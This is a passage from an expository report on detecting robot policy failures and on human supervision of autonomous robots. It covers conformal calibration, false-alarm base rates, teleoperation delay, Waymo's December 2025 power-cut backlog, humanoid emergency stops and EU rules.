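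*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to long tasks by giving a classifier the whole sequence of predictions so far. On four simulated household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, which averaged more than 8,000 time steps, this method had a balanced accuracy of 78%, and the best alternative had 64%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers reported each detector at the setting that gave its best cross-validated result.

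### Setting the threshold

Many of these detectors set their thresholds by conformal calibration, which uses only successful rollouts. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ successful rollouts in the conditions where the robot will work, and keep them out of the detector's training data.
2. Run the detector on each rollout and record its highest score.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and calculate $k = (n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
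4. Sort the recorded scores and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold.
5. Raise an alarm whenever the score in a new rollout exceeds the threshold.

With 50 rollouts and an acceptable false-alarm rate of 5%, $k$ is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest of the rollouts' highest scores. A new successful rollout causes a false alarm only if its highest score ranks in the top two of the 51. If the new rollout comes from the same conditions as the other 50, every rank is equally likely, so the probability is at most 2/51, or 3.9%. This bound holds for any distribution of scores.

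The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 50 rollouts that the researchers might have collected. There is up to a 28% chance that the set they did collect gives a true false-alarm rate above 5%. A lower limit also requires more rollouts. The ten successful rollouts Agia used for the chair task can't guarantee a rate below 1/11, or about 9%, and a limit of one false alarm in 1,000 successful tasks takes 999. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, so even a detector with random scores can satisfy it.

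Scores often rise at particular moments, such as during a grasp, so many detectors use a threshold that changes over time:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + q\,m_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful rollouts at time $t$, and $m_t$ measures the usual spread of those scores. Researchers estimate both from some of the successful rollouts. They then take the largest value of $(s_t - \mu_t)/m_t$ in each of the remaining successful rollouts and apply the same ranking procedure to these values to find $q$.

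Combining detectors weakens the guaranteed limit on false alarms. If two detectors each have a limit of 15%, the limit for the pair is 30%. Liu and colleagues set each of ReAP's two parts to a nominal false-alarm rate of 15%. In 75 successful OpenVLA rollouts, the two parts raised false alarms in 17% and 19%, and the combination in 28%.

The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift because the ranks are no longer equally likely. If low sun makes every image in a new kitchen look unfamiliar, every successful rollout there may score above the old threshold. Römer and colleagues tested FIPER's stricter threshold at nominal false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%. The nominal rates averaged 5.5%, but the observed rate averaged 16%. Their tests included changed objects and starting positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also used the same rollouts for training and calibration, which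 may also account for part of the gap. Recalibrating would restore the guarantee, but it requires successful rollouts from each new kitchen, and probably new ones each time the developer retrains the policy.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot does 1,000 tasks and fails at 20 of them. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 18 of the failures and misses two. It also raises an alarm in 49 of the 980 successful tasks, so only 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27%, are real.

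In general, if $f$ is the failure rate, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{d f}{d f + a(1-f)}$$

Most of the tests described above used roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, or reported a balanced accuracy that gives them equal weight. With 500 failures in 1,000 tasks, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real, but with only two failures, fewer than 4% would be. A good test result can therefore overstate a detector's usefulness on a policy that seldom fails, and the problem grows as the policy improves.

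FIPER's preferred setting would produce about 361 alarms in the original example, 18 of them real. For half of the alarms to be real at a 90% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%. If 10,000 robots each did 50 tasks a day, even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 24,500 false alarms a day for people to handle.

### How early the warning comes

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared detectors on 600 simulated rollouts of π0.5, half of them failures. They fixed the false-alarm rate at 5% and measured the share of failures each detector had detected as the rollouts went on.

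| Detector | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, summing scores over time | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with a network that has memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, as released | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, after fine-tuning | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

None of them reached the 90% in the example above, and the best had detected only 37% of failures by the halfway point. The version of SAFE that sums its scores had the highest final detection rate but reached it slowly. Römer and colleagues found a similar delay when they tested summed scores, mostly because failed rollouts last longer and so accumulate higher totals.

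For an intervention, how long before the failure the alarm comes matters more. Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model to estimate when each failure began in 60 failed rollouts of π0. ReAP detected about 47 of the failures, and its alarms came on average 4.5% of a rollout before the failure began, or about 24 of 535 frames. SAFE and FIPER each detected about 51, but their alarms came on average 2% and 18% of a rollout after the failure began, respectively. Diff-DAgger detected 59 and gave the earliest warnings, but it also raised an alarm in about 93% of successful rollouts, and a detector that raises an alarm in almost every rollout will usually do so before any failure.

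### New tasks and new kinds of failure

A home robot will do tasks that are new to its failure detector. ReAP's balanced accuracy for OpenVLA fell from 77% to 68% on three unfamiliar tasks, even after Liu and colleagues recalibrated it with rollouts from those tasks. Five other detectors scored between 59% and 66%. On physical tasks left out of its training, the progress probe gave failed moments a higher score than normal ones 81% of the time, compared with 60% and 51% for two versions of SAFE.

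Changing the policy can affect a detector just as much. When Zhang and colleagues trained their detector on physical rollouts of π0.5, it also worked well for ACT. But when they trained it on ACT, it was barely better than guessing for π0.5. They suggest this is because π0.5 sometimes misses a toy, picks up the next one and then returns for the first, and a detector trained on ACT may treat any missed toy as a failure.

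The main tests of SAFE, ReAP and Foresight held out tasks or policies, not kinds of failure. A direct test of whether a detector can catch new kinds of failure would train it on missed grasps and stalls, for example, and then measure how many spills it detects. STAC, FIPER and the progress probe learn only from successes, so in a sense every failure they catch is unfamiliar. Their results are some evidence that they can detect unfamiliar failures, but the researchers produced many of those failures by changing the size or position of objects. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the detectors would catch an event such as a glass cracking in the gripper.

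### Unfinished tasks and approaching harm

Most of these detectors are trained to predict whether the robot will finish its task, not whether someone is about to get hurt. If the calibration set includes, as a success, a rollout in which the robot cleared the table but scalded someone, that rollout can raise the alarm threshold so that the detector misses similar accidents.

These studies therefore provide very little evidence about detecting harm before it happens. The closest evidence comes from three of Bhardwaj and colleagues' physical tasks, in which spilling counted as a failure. The progress probe gave failed moments a higher score than normal ones 92% of the time when the robot moved an open bag of candy, 66% when it moved an open bag of coffee beans, and 26% when it poured the beans, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that bean spills are hard to detect because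 the beans take up little of the image and ordinary movements can cause a spill. Each task had only 20 rollouts. Moments were counted as failed only from when the failure began, so even the 92% result doesn't show that the probe could have warned anyone in time.

Failures that cause serious harm are also much rarer, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false. If one task in 100,000 ended in serious failure, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise more than 5,500 false alarms for every correct one. Where failures could endanger people, Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if either of FIPER's two scores is high. With the threshold they recommend for this, the detection rate was 93% and the false-alarm rate was 57%.

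Narrower detectors may be more practical. Liu and colleagues' ContactGuard predicts the result of a grasp as the gripper starts to close and scores it before contact. It targets failed grasps, but a similar check might prevent a robot from crushing a wine glass if developers had enough examples of broken ones. Google DeepMind's robots stop automatically when a person comes too close, without predicting whether the task will succeed. This stop can keep the arm away from a child's hand but can't detect that the robot has picked up the wrong medicine.

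## What a human supervisor can do in time

An alarm prevents harm only if something useful happens next, and automatic stops cover only a few dangers. For the rest, developers rely on people. A person's intervention is meaningful if five conditions hold:

1. The person notices that something is going wrong.
2. The person understands the problem well enough to choose a suitable response.
3. Enough time remains for the response to take effect.
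4. The person has the authority to act and a control that works.
5. The action leads to a safe state.

Researchers can test each condition. They could stage a hazard with a dummy child and cold soup, record whether the supervisor reacts, and ask what the supervisor thought was happening. They could also check whether the supervisor needed permission to act, and where the bowl and the arms ended up. The third condition is a sum of delays:

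$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{network}} + t_{\text{robot}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The first three terms are the times the person takes, $t_{\text{network}}$ is the time signals spend travelling, and $t_{\text{robot}}$ is the time the robot takes to respond. Their sum must be less than $t_{\text{harm}}$, the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the harm.

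Suppose a bowl of soup starts to tip and will spill in two seconds. A parent at the table takes half a second to notice, half a second to decide and half a second to press the stop button, which leaves the robot half a second to respond. If a child's fingers will be inside the closing gripper in half a second, the parent can't press the button in time, and only an automatic stop can help.

### Stopping, correcting, advising and taking over

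People can intervene in four ways, and each tends to fail at a different point.

| Intervention | At the kitchen table | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | A parent presses the stop button as the soup bowl tips | The arms may freeze with the bowl still tilted |
| Correcting | A parent says "leave the phone" as the gripper reaches for it | The policy may not follow the instruction |
| Advising | The robot asks whether a crumpled paper is rubbish, and a remote worker answers | The robot may not detect that it needs advice |
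| Taking over | A remote operator drives the arm and lowers the bowl | The operator may need too long to understand the scene |

Stopping the robot requires the least understanding, because the supervisor only has to see that something is wrong. A correction leaves the policy in control, so it works only if the policy responds properly. RoboArena's strongest policy moved even when an evaluator told it to do nothing, which is a good reason to give every robot a stop control that bypasses the policy. Taking over gives the supervisor the most control but requires the most skill.

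### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic argument that supervising a machine is not necessarily easier than doing its job. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants, where a computer ran the process and a person took over when something went wrong. Designers automated what they could and left people with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, which were often the hardest.

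Operators lose their skill at manual control when they don't use it. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, but after months of only watching, the same operator may overcorrect and then struggle to tell whether the machine is faulty or the correction was wrong. Takeovers also tend to happen in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than usual.

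Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A remote operator who connects to a kitchen in an emergency has no such preparation. The camera may show a bowl and a child without showing that the soup is hot or that the child has just tried to grab the spoon.

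Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's experiments from around 1950, writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

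The half-hour limit may not apply exactly to robots, since a moving robot gives the supervisor more to look at than a steady dial. But staying attentive is likely to get harder as robots improve. A person could probably pay attention while a robot spends 15 minutes clearing a table, but someone who watches robots in eight-hour shifts and sees one serious problem a month is in much the same position as a plant operator.

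The speed of a failure determines what a person can do about it. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, Bainbridge considers manual shutdown usable. If it can fail within seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response, and says the process shouldn't be built if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A table-clearing robot can fail at either speed, since it may stall harmlessly with an empty gripper or close the gripper on someone's hand.

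She also warns that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late, and recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. If a policy keeps adjusting its grip on a slipping bowl, for example, the supervisor may see nothing wrong until the bowl drops.

*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies rather than a new experiment. More than three decades later, Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, found that the original paper's concerns had anticipated later incidents and accidents and were still relevant.

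### What drivers can teach robot supervisors

Cars that ask the driver to take over pose a similar problem. In driving simulators, people usually have their hands back on the wheel within a few seconds of an alarm, but they take longer to understand the traffic around them. A takeover time that measures only when the hands return is therefore weak evidence that the driver will respond correctly.

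The findings on attention probably carry over well to robots, because they concern people watching machines that seldom need intervention. Takeover times carry over less well, because a driver is already in the car, facing the road, with familiar controls and a single task. A remote robot supervisor may have to work out which home is on the screen, what the family asked for, and what the robot is holding. The robot's two arms may also have 14 joints between them, whereas a driver controls a steering wheel and pedals.

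In other ways, robots are easier to supervise than cars. A robot that has set down the plate it was carrying can wait for minutes without causing harm, while a car on a motorway can't wait for its driver to think. Takeover times measured in cars therefore can't safely be used as a minimum or a maximum for robots. None of the robot trials described earlier measured how long a supervisor took to take over, so there is no good figure to use instead.

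### Distance and delay

Network delay also slows a remote supervisor's response. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the median one-way delay between the company's driverless taxis and its staff is about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The image must reach the operator and the command must travel back, so the total delay is about 300 milliseconds for US centres and 500 milliseconds for those abroad.

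If the parent in the soup example were a remote operator with the same reactions, a 300-millisecond delay would leave the robot 0.2 seconds to respond, and a 500-millisecond delay would leave it no time. Both delays are medians, so about half of all signals take longer, and a home network may be even slower.

Delay affects direct control more than advice. An operator driving a robot arm over a slow link tends to move it a little, wait for the picture to catch up, and move it again, because continuous corrections based on old images overshoot. The operator also sees only what the cameras show, so a child standing behind the robot may be out of view. Without force feedback, the operator can't feel how hard the gripper is squeezing.

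Waymo avoids much of this problem by having its staff advise the cars without driving them or watching any of them continuously. When a car requests help, a staff member responds, and the car can use or reject the advice. Some US staff could move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour, but the company said this had never happened outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The car has to handle immediate dangers itself, so the arrangement works only if the car can stop safely and wait.

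There is no common limit on delay. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven self-driving companies about their remote staff. The companies' network delays varied, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that they seem to decide for themselves how much delay is unsafe.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate the number with a simple formula, sometimes called fan-out:

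$$N = \frac{T_{\text{alone}}}{T_{\text{help}}} + 1$$

Here $T_{\text{alone}}$ is how long a robot can work before it needs help, and $T_{\text{help}}$ is how long a person takes to help it. If $T_{\text{alone}}$ is 30 minutes and $T_{\text{help}}$ is two minutes, one person can supervise $30/2 + 1 = 16$ robots. While the supervisor helps one robot, the other 15 keep working. Helping those 15 takes 30 minutes, and then the first robot needs help again.

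One supervisor can help 16 robots without delay only if no two need help at the same time. If all 16 need help at once and each takes two minutes, the last robot waits half an hour, and the average wait is 15 minutes.

Requests for help don't arrive at regular intervals, even on an ordinary day. In a standard queueing model where working and helping times vary randomly around the same averages, the average wait for help is about 5.4 minutes with 16 robots and about 1.3 minutes with eight. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the number of robots, and a company that wants quick responses has to stay well below it.

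False alarms lower the limit further. If they cut the time between alarms from 30 minutes to 10, and each alarm still takes two minutes to check, one person can supervise only six robots. The formula also assumes that the problem can wait, as it can when a robot stalls. A tipping soup bowl requires an immediate response, so a shared supervisor is unsuitable for that job, even at $N = 2$.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. If each request took a minute, the staff could handle at most one request per car about every 43 minutes. They could probably handle requests from each active car more often than that, because not every car is on the road at once.

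### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

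According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's transport regulator, some traffic signals were dark by noon, and its cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for human help rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the regulator classes as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to collect it after the rest. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that help may not always have been necessary.

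If all 829 cars had sent a request at the same moment, 70 staff spending a minute on each would have needed about 12 minutes to answer them all, even with no requests from other cities.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops rather than cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it has per car.

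Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to IMPO's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage*. That seems mostly right. The cars detected that they needed help, and the staff had the knowledge and authority to give it, but too many requests came in at once for them to respond in time. Stopping also did not make the cars safe, since a stopped car can be dangerous if it is in the way of an ambulance. Some of the cars blocked each other, and a commentary from Stanford CIS points out that clearing the jam could therefore require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if staff handle each car separately.

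Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power so that they send fewer requests. The alert gives people more time. Telling the cars about outages reduces the need for people but leaves more decisions to the cars' software.

A fleet of home robots would have the same problem, possibly more often. Many families eat at about the same time, so requests from table-clearing robots would bunch together every evening. A network failure or a faulty update could make thousands of robots request help at once.

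### When cutting the power is dangerous

An industrial arm bolted to the floor can be made safe by locking its joints with brakes and cutting the power. This doesn't work for a two-legged robot, which needs power to balance. Prather and Keller (2025) warn in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that a humanoid can fall even with its joints locked, because the locked pose may be unstable. Pressing an emergency stop that cuts the power could therefore cause the accident the person was trying to prevent.

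The average humanoid in their review is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. A rigid pole of that height, starting from a five-degree lean, takes about 1.2 seconds to hit the floor. A real robot would crumple or stumble, but a parent would still have very little time to pull a toddler away.

In a safer stop, the robot would slow its arms, put both feet on the ground, set down its load, and sit or lie down before the power goes off. Each stage needs working motors, sensors and software, some of which may have just failed. The movements can also create hazards, such as an arm that swings out to restore balance. Prather and Keller discuss keeping people at least the robot's height away from it, as an illustration and not a recommendation. For a robot 1.6 metres tall, that would leave nowhere for anyone else to stand in most kitchens.

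The robot in the kitchen example has wheels, so it would probably stay upright without power. But its arms might sag, or its gripper might open and drop the soup.

Engineers usually rate a safety function by its rate of dangerous failures per hour. This measure suits a relay or a brake better than it suits balance, because a robot can fall with every part in working order if someone bumps into it at the wrong moment. Prather and Keller found no standard test for whether a humanoid's balance is good enough to count as a safety function.

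### Standards and laws on stopping

Safety standards are only beginning to cover robots that balance. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their installation, but according to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, it does not address the risks of robots moving around. The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. In June 2026 this was still a committee draft under consultation. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover homes.

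Home robots come under ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. It requires makers to minimise instability, but according to Prather and Keller it does not deal with robots that balance themselves. iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2024) lists a revision as not yet published.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has more general rules. Its text on EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

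- After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to the motors concerned.
- An operational stop can leave the power on, but the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition.
- An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and can trigger protective movements.

A humanoid standing still under power would presumably be in an operational stop, and would have to sit or lie down before a normal stop. Because the regulation permits protective movements, the robot could also kneel before an emergency stop cuts its power. The regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard, and the machine must not drop what it is holding. A remotely supervised robot carrying a bowl of soup therefore needs a safe response to a lost connection that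 works without its supervisor.

The regulation also provides for a human supervisor of autonomous mobile machines. According to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, the machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. These rules give the supervisor the authority and means to act, but a machine could comply with them and still send its alerts too late.

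Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the five conditions. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for problems, override them and halt them in a safe state. It also mentions the tendency to trust a machine too much. But amendments published in July 2026 changed how the Act applies to machinery. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now be set only under the Machinery Regulation, in further rules that the European Commission has to write. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says these rules must apply from 2 August 2028.

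So Article 14 is unlikely to bind most robot makers directly. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* says the change should preserve an equivalent level of health and safety. Whether it does so for supervision will depend on rules the Commission has yet to adopt.

### Learning from corrections

An intervention can also help after the event, by showing the policy what it should have done. Physical Intelligence built this into a model called π\*0.6. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe the method:

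1. The robot attempts a task many times. In some attempts, an expert watches and briefly takes over when the robot makes a mistake.
2. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network learns to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain until success.
4. Software uses these predictions to judge each movement. If the predicted remainder falls from 100 steps to 80 after the robot has taken only 10, the robot has gained 10 steps.
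5. The policy trains on all the data, with movements above a threshold labelled "positive" and the rest "negative". At run time, the robot asks the policy for "positive" movements.

The software labels every human correction "positive" without scoring it. This is reasonable if experts always correct well, but a clumsy correction would also enter the training data as a good example.

On the hardest tasks, Amin and colleagues' method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. For box assembly, they collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with interventions in each of two rounds. The final policy succeeded in about 90% of attempts at both folding and labelling the box.

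These results do not show how much the corrections contributed. In a T-shirt-folding task, the policy's success rate rose above 90% through practice without corrections. In another test, after practice alone, the policy folded a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. The researchers think corrections are most useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. They don't expect corrections to be enough, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts are inconsistent.

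For rare dangers, though, corrections have an advantage over practice because the robot doesn't have to learn by trial and error. An operator who lowers a tipping bowl gives the policy an example of a safe recovery before anyone is scalded. *OopsieRecover* (2026) describes a method for keeping more of the information in such an example. The method records the moments before the takeover, which show what the robot was doing wrong, along with the person's movements and the type of correction. It then uses each group of similar corrections to form a common training objective.

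### What a falling intervention count means

Companies often treat fewer interventions as a sign of progress. The count depends on the supervisor as well as the robot:

$$\frac{\text{interventions}}{\text{hour}} = \frac{\text{problems}}{\text{hour}} \times \text{share acted on} + \frac{\text{unneeded interventions}}{\text{hour}}$$

Suppose a robot has 20 problems in 100 hours and an attentive supervisor acts on 18. A year later, the robot still has 20 problems in 100 hours, but the supervisor has grown used to the robot and acts on nine. The intervention rate has halved although the robot is no better, and missed problems have risen from two to 11. The rate would also halve if the company gave the robot easier work, such as folding towels instead of clearing tables.

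Requests for human help can also fall because a company changes the rules for when its robots ask. Waymo's cars now send fewer requests during power cuts for this reason. They may well drive just as safely as before, but the drop in requests isn't evidence of that.

Intervention counts also depend on how an intervention is defined. In a letter, Senator Markey's office cited a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported only 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The senator's office called the reason for the gap unclear. The two figures may count different things, since a remote worker can help a car without anyone recording a disengagement.

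To tell these explanations apart, a company could have reviewers watch a random sample of recorded hours, including hours without interventions, and count the problems the supervisor missed. It could also repeat a fixed set of tasks after each update. Staged hazards would measure the supervisor's attention directly, but Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a system if it is deliberately made to fail more often to keep them alert.

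Improving a robot can weaken its supervision because the supervisor gets less practice. If problems fall from 20 a day to one a month, the supervisor may face a serious emergency after weeks without touching the controls. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.
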